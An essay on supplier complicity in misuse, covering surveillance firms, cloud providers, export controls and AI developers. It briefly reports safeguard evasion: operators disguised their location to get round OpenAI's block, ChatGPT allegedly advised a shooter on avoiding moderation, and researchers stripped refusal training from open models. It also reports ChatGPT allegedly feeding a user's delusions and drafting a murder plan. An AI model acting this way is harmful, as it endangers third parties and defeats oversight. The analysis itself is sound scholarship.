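The best argument for requiring purpose is that almost anything sold to a brutal government helps it in some way. Its soldiers eat bread and use electricity, and its treasury collects taxes from every company in the country. If knowing about that help were enough for liability, every business there would be an accomplice. The Second Circuit worried that private plaintiffs could then impose embargoes that their own government had decided against. A company that leaves may also hurt ordinary people more than it hurts the regime.

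This is a good reason to protect the baker, but a purpose test also protects van Anraat. We can distinguish them by how much they contributed to the wrong. Bread keeps soldiers alive for everything they do, good and bad, whereas Iraq could not have made its mustard gas without van Anraat's chemical. The Chamber of Commerce observes that where courts have rejected the purpose test, the argument has mostly been about what counts as substantial help. That seems a better question to argue about. Talisman's royalties would still be a hard case, since money can buy either weapons or hospitals, but the company could no longer defend itself just by saying it wanted oil.

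### China's Golden Shield

The Chinese government banned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, in 1999, and has since detained and tortured many of its members. In 2011 a group of members and their relatives sued the American company Cisco, which makes networking equipment. They said it had helped build the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that police used to find members.

The dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) sets out the plaintiffs' allegations. Chinese engineers could not build the surveillance system themselves, so the authorities turned to American companies. In internal files, Cisco called Falun Gong an "evil cult" and promised to satisfy the system's repressive aims. In brochures at Chinese trade shows, it advertised its technology as useful for the "douzheng", or violent struggle, against the movement. Its engineers in California then designed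 software that identified Falun Gong members by their patterns of internet use.

No court has established whether this is true. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* reports that Cisco denies wrongdoing and says it doesn't customize products to facilitate repression. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supported Cisco, says the company lawfully sold networking hardware and software that US export rules permitted.

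A federal appeals court had let the case go ahead in 2023 and held that knowledge was enough, contrary to *Talisman*. On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that courts may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute, which left that disagreement unresolved. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that only Congress should create a right to sue, and that cases like this one inevitably interfere with foreign policy. The ruling prevents people from suing under that statute over the torture itself, and therefore over help with it. One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. The Court held that this law covers people who "subject" someone to torture, not those who assist them, and two of the three dissenters agreed.

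Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that Cisco had not disputed that international law forbids helping with torture. She also doubted that the case would damage relations with China, since Congress and the administration had already condemned the persecution. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, whose author had backed the plaintiffs in court, points out that the justices could have sent the case back for a lower court to examine the evidence.

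The majority never discussed what Cisco knew or wanted. The moral dispute is mostly about customization. If Cisco designed a feature to identify Falun Gong members and sold it for use against them, finding them was the feature's purpose, and Cisco would be to blame even under the intent standard. If it sold Chinese police the same routers it sold everyone else, the case is more like Talisman's, and blame would depend on what Cisco knew and how much its routers contributed to the harm.

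### Is spyware still a case of misuse?

The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, which secretly takes over a phone and copies its messages, photographs and location. NSO says it sells Pegasus only to government agencies, for use against terrorism and serious crime. In 2019 NSO's customers reached about 1,400 devices through a flaw in WhatsApp. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, identified more than 100 of the targets as journalists, human rights defenders and other members of civil society.

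Using Pegasus on a journalist because of her reporting is misuse in the ordinary sense, since no well-meaning customer would do it. But the software breaks into her phone in exactly the same way as it breaks into a kidnapper's, and the only difference is the customer's choice of target. NSO can call the persecution of journalists an unwanted side effect of its business, but not the covert intrusion, because that is what it sells. Even under the intent standard, then, NSO has to justify the intrusion itself, for instance by showing that a court approved it and that the crime was serious enough.

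NSO also does badly under the foreseeability standard. More than 7% of the known targets in 2019 were people no legitimate customer should have been hacking, whereas only one in 50,000 of the voice-cloning firm's customers is a thief. NSO vets each customer before a sale and can switch off its access afterwards. In court it said it had cut off ten customers for abuse. This counts in its favour, but it also shows that NSO knew about the problem and could act on it.

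WhatsApp and its parent company, Meta, sued NSO in California. NSO argued that foreign governments had operated the software and that it shared their immunity from lawsuits. The courts rejected this. WhatsApp's lawyers, citing testimony from NSO's staff, said that a customer only had to enter a phone number and press a button, and that NSO's system did the rest. In December 2024 a federal judge held NSO liable for hacking and for breaking WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 for its losses and $167 million in punitive damages. The judge later cut the punitive damages to about $4 million and ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp.

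The judge did not have to decide whether NSO was an accomplice, because she held it liable for its own break-in. According to WhatsApp, NSO carried out the hacking itself, against targets its customers chose, rather than just selling them the tools. But the award compensated WhatsApp, not the journalists. Anyone who wanted to blame NSO for what happened to the journalists would still have to account for the governments' role in choosing the targets.

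Two French companies sold systems that monitor whole networks instead of breaking into single phones. In 2007 one of them, Amesys, agreed to supply a system to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. After the regime fell in 2011, journalists found a monitoring centre in Tripoli with the company's name on its walls. Libyans later told French judges that interrogators had tortured them and confronted them with their own messages. Amesys's owner said the contract was signed when Western governments were renewing relations with Libya and wanted its help against terrorism. But according to French press reports, the company had negotiated with Abdullah Senussi, Gaddafi's intelligence chief. A Paris court had convicted Senussi in his absence in 1999 over the bombing of a French airliner that killed 170 people, so a French company could easily have learned about his past.

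Former Amesys managers later ran Nexa, which sold a similar system to Egypt in 2014. The year before, the army had seized power there and the security forces had shot hundreds of protesters. In June 2021 French investigating judges charged executives of both companies with complicity in torture. The Paris Court of Appeal later upheld the charges over Libya and annulled those over Egypt, without deciding whether anyone was guilty.

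French law on complicity is much closer to the Tesch trial than to *Talisman*. In September 2021 France's highest criminal court ruled on the cement maker Lafarge, which had paid armed groups in Syria, including ISIS, to keep a factory open. The court held that an accomplice to crimes against humanity must help the perpetrators and know that they are committing the crimes or are about to, but need not share their aims. It treated Lafarge's wish to carry on its business as a motive, which did not rule out complicity. If judges treat surveillance companies in the same way, wanting only to make a sale will not be a defence.

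### Learning about a use after the sale

In August 2025, *The Guardian*, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. The archive had reached about 11,500 terabytes, or some 200 million hours of audio, most of it on servers in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to help choose bombing targets in Gaza, and that the system had also prevented attacks on Israelis.

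Cloud storage is a general-purpose technology, and Microsoft's terms forbid using it for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025 the company said an internal review had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the newspaper reports, it ordered a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that this review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and that Microsoft had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Its other work for the Israeli government continued.

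If Microsoft learned of the archive only in August, it acted within about seven weeks, and there is little to fault in its response. It is harder to say whether it should have known sooner. Microsoft said it does not look at what its customers store, which is a good policy, since hospitals and newspapers use the same service. But the second review relied on Microsoft's own business records and messages, not on the customer's files, and the company could have examined those records at any time without invading anyone's privacy. *The Guardian* also reported that Microsoft's engineers had worked closely with the unit since a 2021 meeting between the unit's commander and Microsoft's chief executive. Microsoft said the two had not discussed what the unit would store.

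*The Guardian*'s sources said that the unit had quickly moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre and planned to use Amazon's cloud. If so, withdrawing the service may not have protected anyone, but it still ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance. If Microsoft had kept providing the storage knowing how it was being used, it could no longer have called itself an unwitting supplier.

Microsoft could withdraw because it was renting out a service. Van Anraat had sold a chemical and could not take it back once Iraq had turned it into gas, but he could have refused the next shipment. As a supplier's relationship with a customer continues, the supplier has more chances to act on what it learns and can rely less on what it believed when it signed the contract.

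### Export controls as a rule of foresight

In criminal trials and lawsuits, courts look back at what a supplier knew. Export controls apply before the goods leave the country. A company that wants to export a controlled item applies for a licence, and officials consider what the buyer might do with the item and decide whether the risk is acceptable. They don't have to show that the exporter wants any harm.

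The main international list of controlled items comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement among some 40 countries. According to Riebe and colleagues, its members added intrusion software to the list in 2013, and the EU followed with rules requiring a separate licence for each export. A member state should refuse the licence if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer might use the equipment for internal repression.

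Licensing also makes some cases easier to prove. The Turkish government used FinFisher, a German spyware program, in 2016 and 2017, although Germany had never approved its export. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers with breaking the licensing rules. A court could convict them without deciding what they thought Turkey would do with the program, or whether anyone came to harm.

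But export controls can also restrict technology that protects people. The United States long restricted exports of encryption, which also protects dissidents from the kind of surveillance that worries the EU. Security companies complained that a vague definition of intrusion software would cover the tools they use to find and fix flaws, and the Wassenaar countries added exceptions for some of those tools.

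An export licence doesn't prove that a sale was right. Israel licensed NSO's exports, for example. Governments weigh alliances, jobs and intelligence alongside human rights, and a supplier may know things about its customer that it never told the licensing office.

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 also covers cyber-surveillance items that are not on its control list, since no list can include every new product. It defines cyber-surveillance items as those "specially designed" for the covert surveillance of people through their data. Microsoft's cloud storage would not qualify, however a customer used it. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities tell it that such an item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter that is "aware" of such an intended use from its own due diligence must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require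 a licence.

The word "aware" makes this a knowledge standard, so exporters can benefit from not investigating, as they can under other such standards. The European Commission tried to close this gap in guidelines published in 2024. Under the guidelines, the mere possibility of abuse does not make an exporter aware of it, but exporters must take steps to inform themselves about the buyer and the likely use. The guidelines are not binding, but the regulation lets member states go further and require a licence whenever an exporter has *grounds for suspecting* such a use. Under that rule, a company negotiating to sell an internet-monitoring system to a man like Senussi would need a licence even if nobody at the company had asked what he wanted it for.

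## How does it apply to companies that build general-purpose AI models?

A general-purpose AI model is not trained for a particular job. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a language model learns by filling in words its developer has removed from ordinary text. This training also enables it to write children's stories, draft contracts and debug code, so the developer can predict very little about what a particular customer will ask for. But if the model runs on the developer's own computers, every request and answer passes through them, which lets the developer see its customers' work more closely than a chemical supplier could.

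### Civilian AI in war

Trusilo and Danks (2024) argue in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* that developers are morally responsible for the uses of their systems that they could reasonably foresee, whatever they intended. Suppose a machine kills somebody whenever you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If you have never heard of the machine, you are not to blame for the death. But if you throw a rock at someone's head, you can't escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land.

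They think developers of civilian AI can foresee that people will use it in active conflict, including for support work such as logistics and sorting intelligence, and in hostile acts that fall short of war, such as disinformation campaigns. They think developers can also foresee that its use in conflict will affect how the law of war applies, because a civilian system that helps an army may become a legitimate target. The defence contractor Palantir had already demonstrated a battlefield assistant built on a free language model from EleutherAI, which apparently never designed it for war.

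A developer can reduce this responsibility, or even remove it, by taking precautions. Trusilo and Danks propose three:

1. Before release, have non-experts and experts use the system for tasks such as planning an attack, and compare the results. If students do nearly as well as experienced commanders, the system may be replacing years of training. (A third group of students without the AI would make this easier to judge.)
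2. Hide identifying marks in the model's outputs and in its weights, the numbers that a trained model consists of, so that investigators can trace a harmful system to its source.
3. Monitor for uses in conflict and report them to a clearinghouse run by the government.

The second measure helps to find out whose model somebody misused, but it doesn't prevent the misuse. Trusilo and Danks knew of no working way to mark a model's weights when they wrote. In defence of the third measure, monitoring, they argue that it need not invade privacy and that privacy objections fail because companies already make money from their users' data. The second argument is weak because a company's bad data practices don't entitle it to read more of its users' data.

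An obvious objection to judging these companies by foreseeable harm is that a hammer manufacturer can also foresee that somebody will use a hammer as a weapon. Trusilo and Danks answer that AI is different because it improves almost every other technology. A commercial aircraft engine can power a missile, but it can't help design the missile or choose its target, as AI can. This shows that AI can do more harm than a hammer, but not that its developer can foresee any particular harm, which is generally harder to predict when a technology has more uses.

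"Use in conflict" is also very broad and covers much that isn't wrong, such as Ukraine's use of commercial facial recognition to identify dead soldiers. A better answer to the objection is that a hammer maker can do almost nothing to prevent assaults without ruining the hammer, whereas an AI developer can test its model, train it to refuse some requests and close accounts. Understood this way, the argument doesn't extend to hammer makers, and it implies that a student who publishes a small program for sorting photographs has to do far less than a company whose model can plan an attack.

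### Foresight on record

Before releasing a model, large AI developers test what a malicious customer could do with it. In April 2026, according to Happe and colleagues, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The British government's AI Security Institute reported that the model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Anthropic limited public access to the model.

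If Anthropic had instead released the model to everyone without safeguards, and criminals had used it to break into hospitals, its test results would have shown that it could have foreseen the harm. Test results written before a release also avoid the problem of hindsight. A company deserves more blame if it ignores them and less if it acts on them. This gives companies a reason not to test, but one that didn't would have to explain why it skipped a precaution that its competitors take.

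These test results can mislead, though. Wang and colleagues point out that a system built for one task, such as screening job applicants, can be tested against known answers within that task. A general-purpose model isn't limited to one task, and evaluators often test it with multiple-choice questions that look little like what people do with it. A reassuring result is therefore weak evidence that misuse was unforeseeable. A worrying result may overstate the danger, since a model that passes a virology exam might be little help in a laboratory, but it still gives the developer a reason to investigate further before release.

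### Hosted models and published weights

Some developers keep a model on their own computers and let customers use it over the internet. Others publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately.

A developer that hosts its model can refuse requests, close accounts, and correct or withdraw the model. Like the voice-cloning firm, it is therefore more to blame if it learns of misuse and does nothing. A developer that has published the weights can't do any of this, so we can't blame it for failing to close an account. But it gave up that control knowingly, and nobody can recall the copies, so most of its duty of care falls before publication.

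A safeguard deserves less credit if the developer publishes the model's weights. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, and the training stops 90% of attempts on a hosted service. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites several experiments in which researchers removed such training from a model. Once one person has done this and shared the result, the safeguard stops hardly anyone who wants to avoid it. Before publishing the weights, the developer should estimate the harm as if the safeguard did not exist.

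Trusilo and Danks imagine a company that finds a modified version of its model in a disinformation campaign and responds by restricting access or changing the model. They overlook that this works only if the company still hosts the model.

Publishing weights also does a lot of good. A hospital can run the model without sending patients' records to another company, and independent researchers can examine it. If equally capable weights are already public, one more set adds little danger. The case against publishing is therefore much stronger for the first model that makes a serious crime easy.

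### When another company changes the model

The voice-cloning firm might have built its product on a larger developer's speech model. Williams and colleagues explain that companies that adapt a model can make it more dangerous, possibly by accident, by improving its abilities or weakening its safeguards. The original developer can't predict every change, and the company making the change may know too little about the model to see the risk.

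Suppose the developer's speech model comes with a working consent check, and the voice-cloning firm removes it to attract customers. The firm is plainly to blame. The developer has a good excuse if its contract forbade the change and it had no sign of the removal. It loses that excuse if it finds out and keeps supplying the model.

A modification lowers the original developer's blame most when it adds a danger that the developer had no reason to expect. If another firm trained the model on private recordings so that it could imitate a terrified child, the developer could fairly say that it didn't create that ability. It couldn't say that if the model already had the ability and the firm had only removed an instruction to refuse.

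Each company may also assume that the other has dealt with the problem. If the developer expects the firm to verify consent, and the firm expects the model to refuse suspicious requests, neither company checks. Either could have discovered this by asking, so both are at fault. Williams and colleagues recommend that governments regulating the original developers also require them to reduce the risks from later modifications. They recommend adding rules for the companies that modify models only where those companies could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

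### Influence campaigns on ChatGPT

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two covert influence campaigns. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of their claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names.

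OpenAI had foreseen this kind of misuse. By its own account in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, it had been reporting on malicious uses of its models for two and a half years. It also blocked access from Russia, but the operators got around the block by disguising their location.

The particular users were harder to recognize. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and the Iranians used it to polish articles and pitches to editors. Honest people ask for the same things every day, so a model that refused such requests would be useless to real journalists. OpenAI had to notice a pattern across many innocent-looking requests. It then closed the accounts and told the authorities.

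On these facts, OpenAI resembles the voice-cloning firm that takes reasonable care and still fails to stop a few thieves. But OpenAI supplied the facts, and it decides what to publish about itself. The first of the Iranian articles appeared in July 2025, so the operators may have been using ChatGPT for more than a year. To judge whether OpenAI acted quickly enough, we would need to know when it first had reason to suspect them.

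### Sexualized images made with Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, can edit photographs. In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began telling it to undress women in pictures they found there, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

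Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January 2026 X limited the feature to paying subscribers, and a few days later it said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop producing the images, and the European Commission opened its own investigation later that month.

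The intent standard probably excuses xAI. The company had offered a "spicy" mode for adult material since 2025, but that does not show it wanted users to humiliate strangers. xAI does very badly under the foreseeability standard. Apps that undress women in photographs had been notorious since at least 2019, and X's announcement in January suggests that xAI could have blocked such requests earlier. The defence that a tool is neutral is also weaker here than it would be for ordinary photo-editing software, because users only typed a sentence and xAI's own system made and published the picture. Limiting the feature to subscribers meant that the company would collect money from people who kept misusing it.

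Musk was right that the users were to blame. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) don't deny that users can be at fault, but they worry that AI companies use this to distract from their own decisions. Public attention is limited, and if people talk only about punishing users, they may never ask why the feature was available.

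### When a chatbot's user attacks someone else

By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over harm to users and other people, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*. Some of these suits are about how ChatGPT behaves towards its users. Tech Justice Law, an American legal group, filed three suits in October over psychological harm and the death of a 15-year-old, and Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes a Canadian mother's suit over her daughter's suicide. Other suits are about misuse by users who attacked someone else.

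#### Tumbler Ridge

Thirty of the suits were new claims over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where a teenager killed eight people and then herself on 10 February 2026. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that OpenAI had flagged and banned her account in June 2025, after she repeatedly described scenes of gun violence. Employees discussed calling the police, but the company decided against it. The province, which is also suing, makes the stronger allegation that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

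The victims of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). It argues that it had no duty to warn anyone, unlike a psychotherapist whose patient threatens a specific person. In December, the judge ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, but she had not yet ruled on whether the suits could go ahead (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

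One complaint is that ChatGPT helped the shooter. The magazine *Mother Jones* reported that it had advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation and on making a 3D-printed gun. OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs quote selectively, and that ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of her requests and urged her more than 500 times to seek professional help. The refusals are good evidence that the safeguards often worked, but they are also evidence that OpenAI's system repeatedly detected a problem with the same person's requests. Both sides say she used ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025, months after the ban, so closing her account had not kept her out.

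The other complaint is that OpenAI didn't call the police. A general duty to report violent conversations would have serious drawbacks. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. If software flags 90 of the attackers and one in 10,000 of everybody else, the police will receive about 100,000 reports on innocent people, or more than 1,000 for each attacker flagged. Many of those people would be novelists, or unhappy people who had confided in a chatbot because they were afraid to tell anyone else.

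But employees had looked at the automatically flagged case and thought it serious enough to discuss calling the police. Once a company has gone that far, one more telephone call takes little effort, and the comparison with a psychotherapist matters less morally than it does in court. A neighbour who had read the same messages would not be excused merely because she wasn't a therapist. If British Columbia's allegation is true, the warning also reached the people who could act on it, and they would need a good reason for rejecting it. One possible reason is that the messages contained no credible sign of a plan. The released conversations may help show whether they did.

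#### Florida and North Carolina

A widow claims that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI says it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn. If that is right, we can't fault it for failing to call the police about him. But a complaint about ChatGPT's answers depends only on whether OpenAI should have expected *some* user to ask for such help. OpenAI also seems to be relying on freedom of speech, since Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes her reply to that defence.

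A suit reported in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* is harder to classify because it alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him. If so, she both misused the product and was harmed by it. Hart and Honoré's argument covers only informed choices, and a person acting on delusions that the product encouraged is hardly well informed. OpenAI could then rely much less on the fact that the choice was hers.

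### Trying to rule out a use in advance

Anthropic foresaw that its model Claude could be used for autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans, and it asked the US government for assurances against both uses. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October.

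Under the intent standard, Anthropic did not need to ask for anything, because it could have sold Claude to the Pentagon without wanting either use. Under the foreseeability standard, its request counts in its favour. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. So the control that makes a developer answerable for misuse can also make it an unwelcome supplier. The government's concern is reasonable, since few people would want a private company to decide which lawful orders an army can carry out. But a supplier can refuse to take part in a use it objects to without claiming any right to command the army.

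Research at Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered weaknesses in cryptography, which protects bank transfers and private messages. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They had also told the US government, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

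Nobody is known to have misused these findings, so the companies were acting only on harm they foresaw. Keeping quiet is a sensible first step, but other researchers may find the same weaknesses, and people who depend on the flawed systems can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside a few labs. The restriction is easiest to justify as a way to gain time for repairs, so the companies must also tell the people who can fix the weaknesses.

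### What fault would American law require?

The main standards that American legislators proposed for AI developers in 2025 and 2026 range from requiring intent or recklessness to requiring no fault.

| Measure | When the developer is liable | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | For the gravest harms, only if it acted intentionally or recklessly, provided that it has published safety reports | Introduced in 2026 |
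| Federal AI LEAD Act | If it took too little care over design or warnings. For some defects, without fault | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
| Rhode Island S 358 | Without fault, for some injuries to people who weren't using the system, but not if the user intended the harm | Introduced in 2025 and did not pass that year |
| California SB 53 | If it breaks rules on safety planning and reporting, whether or not anyone is harmed | Signed in September 2025, in force since January 2026 |
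| New York RAISE Act | If it breaks similar rules | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |

The Illinois bill would cover disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of damage. OpenAI supported it in the spring of 2026, saying it focused on serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it because developers would escape almost all liability in return for publishing documents. The bill would excuse a developer that was merely careless, even if 100 people died as a result. But if a developer's own published report describes a danger, the developer will struggle to deny that it knew about the risk when it released the model.

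The AI LEAD Act is closer to the foreseeability standard. Its sponsors, Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, want AI companies to be liable for unsafe products, as other manufacturers are. Critics in the industry fear that the cost of lawsuits would slow development and fall hardest on small companies. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

Supporters of strict liability, such as the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, point out that a victim who alleges negligence has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. With a new kind of AI, nobody may know which precautions would have worked. If the developer has to pay anyway, it has a reason to find out. Critics usually object that a careful company pays as much as a careless one for the same accident. The Rhode Island bill would do little about deliberate misuse in any case, because it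 makes an exception when the user intended the harm.

California's law requires the largest developers to report serious safety incidents and to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, which it defines partly by whether they are "foreseeable". The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the law, while several industry groups wanted a single national standard instead. The law doesn't give victims of misuse a new right to compensation, but the published plans could help them show what a developer had foreseen.

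In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalizing AI developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Read literally, this would protect a developer that knew about the misuse as fully as one that couldn't have foreseen it. Supporters of national rules argue that a developer can't reasonably follow 50 different sets of state rules, but a single national standard of care would address that.
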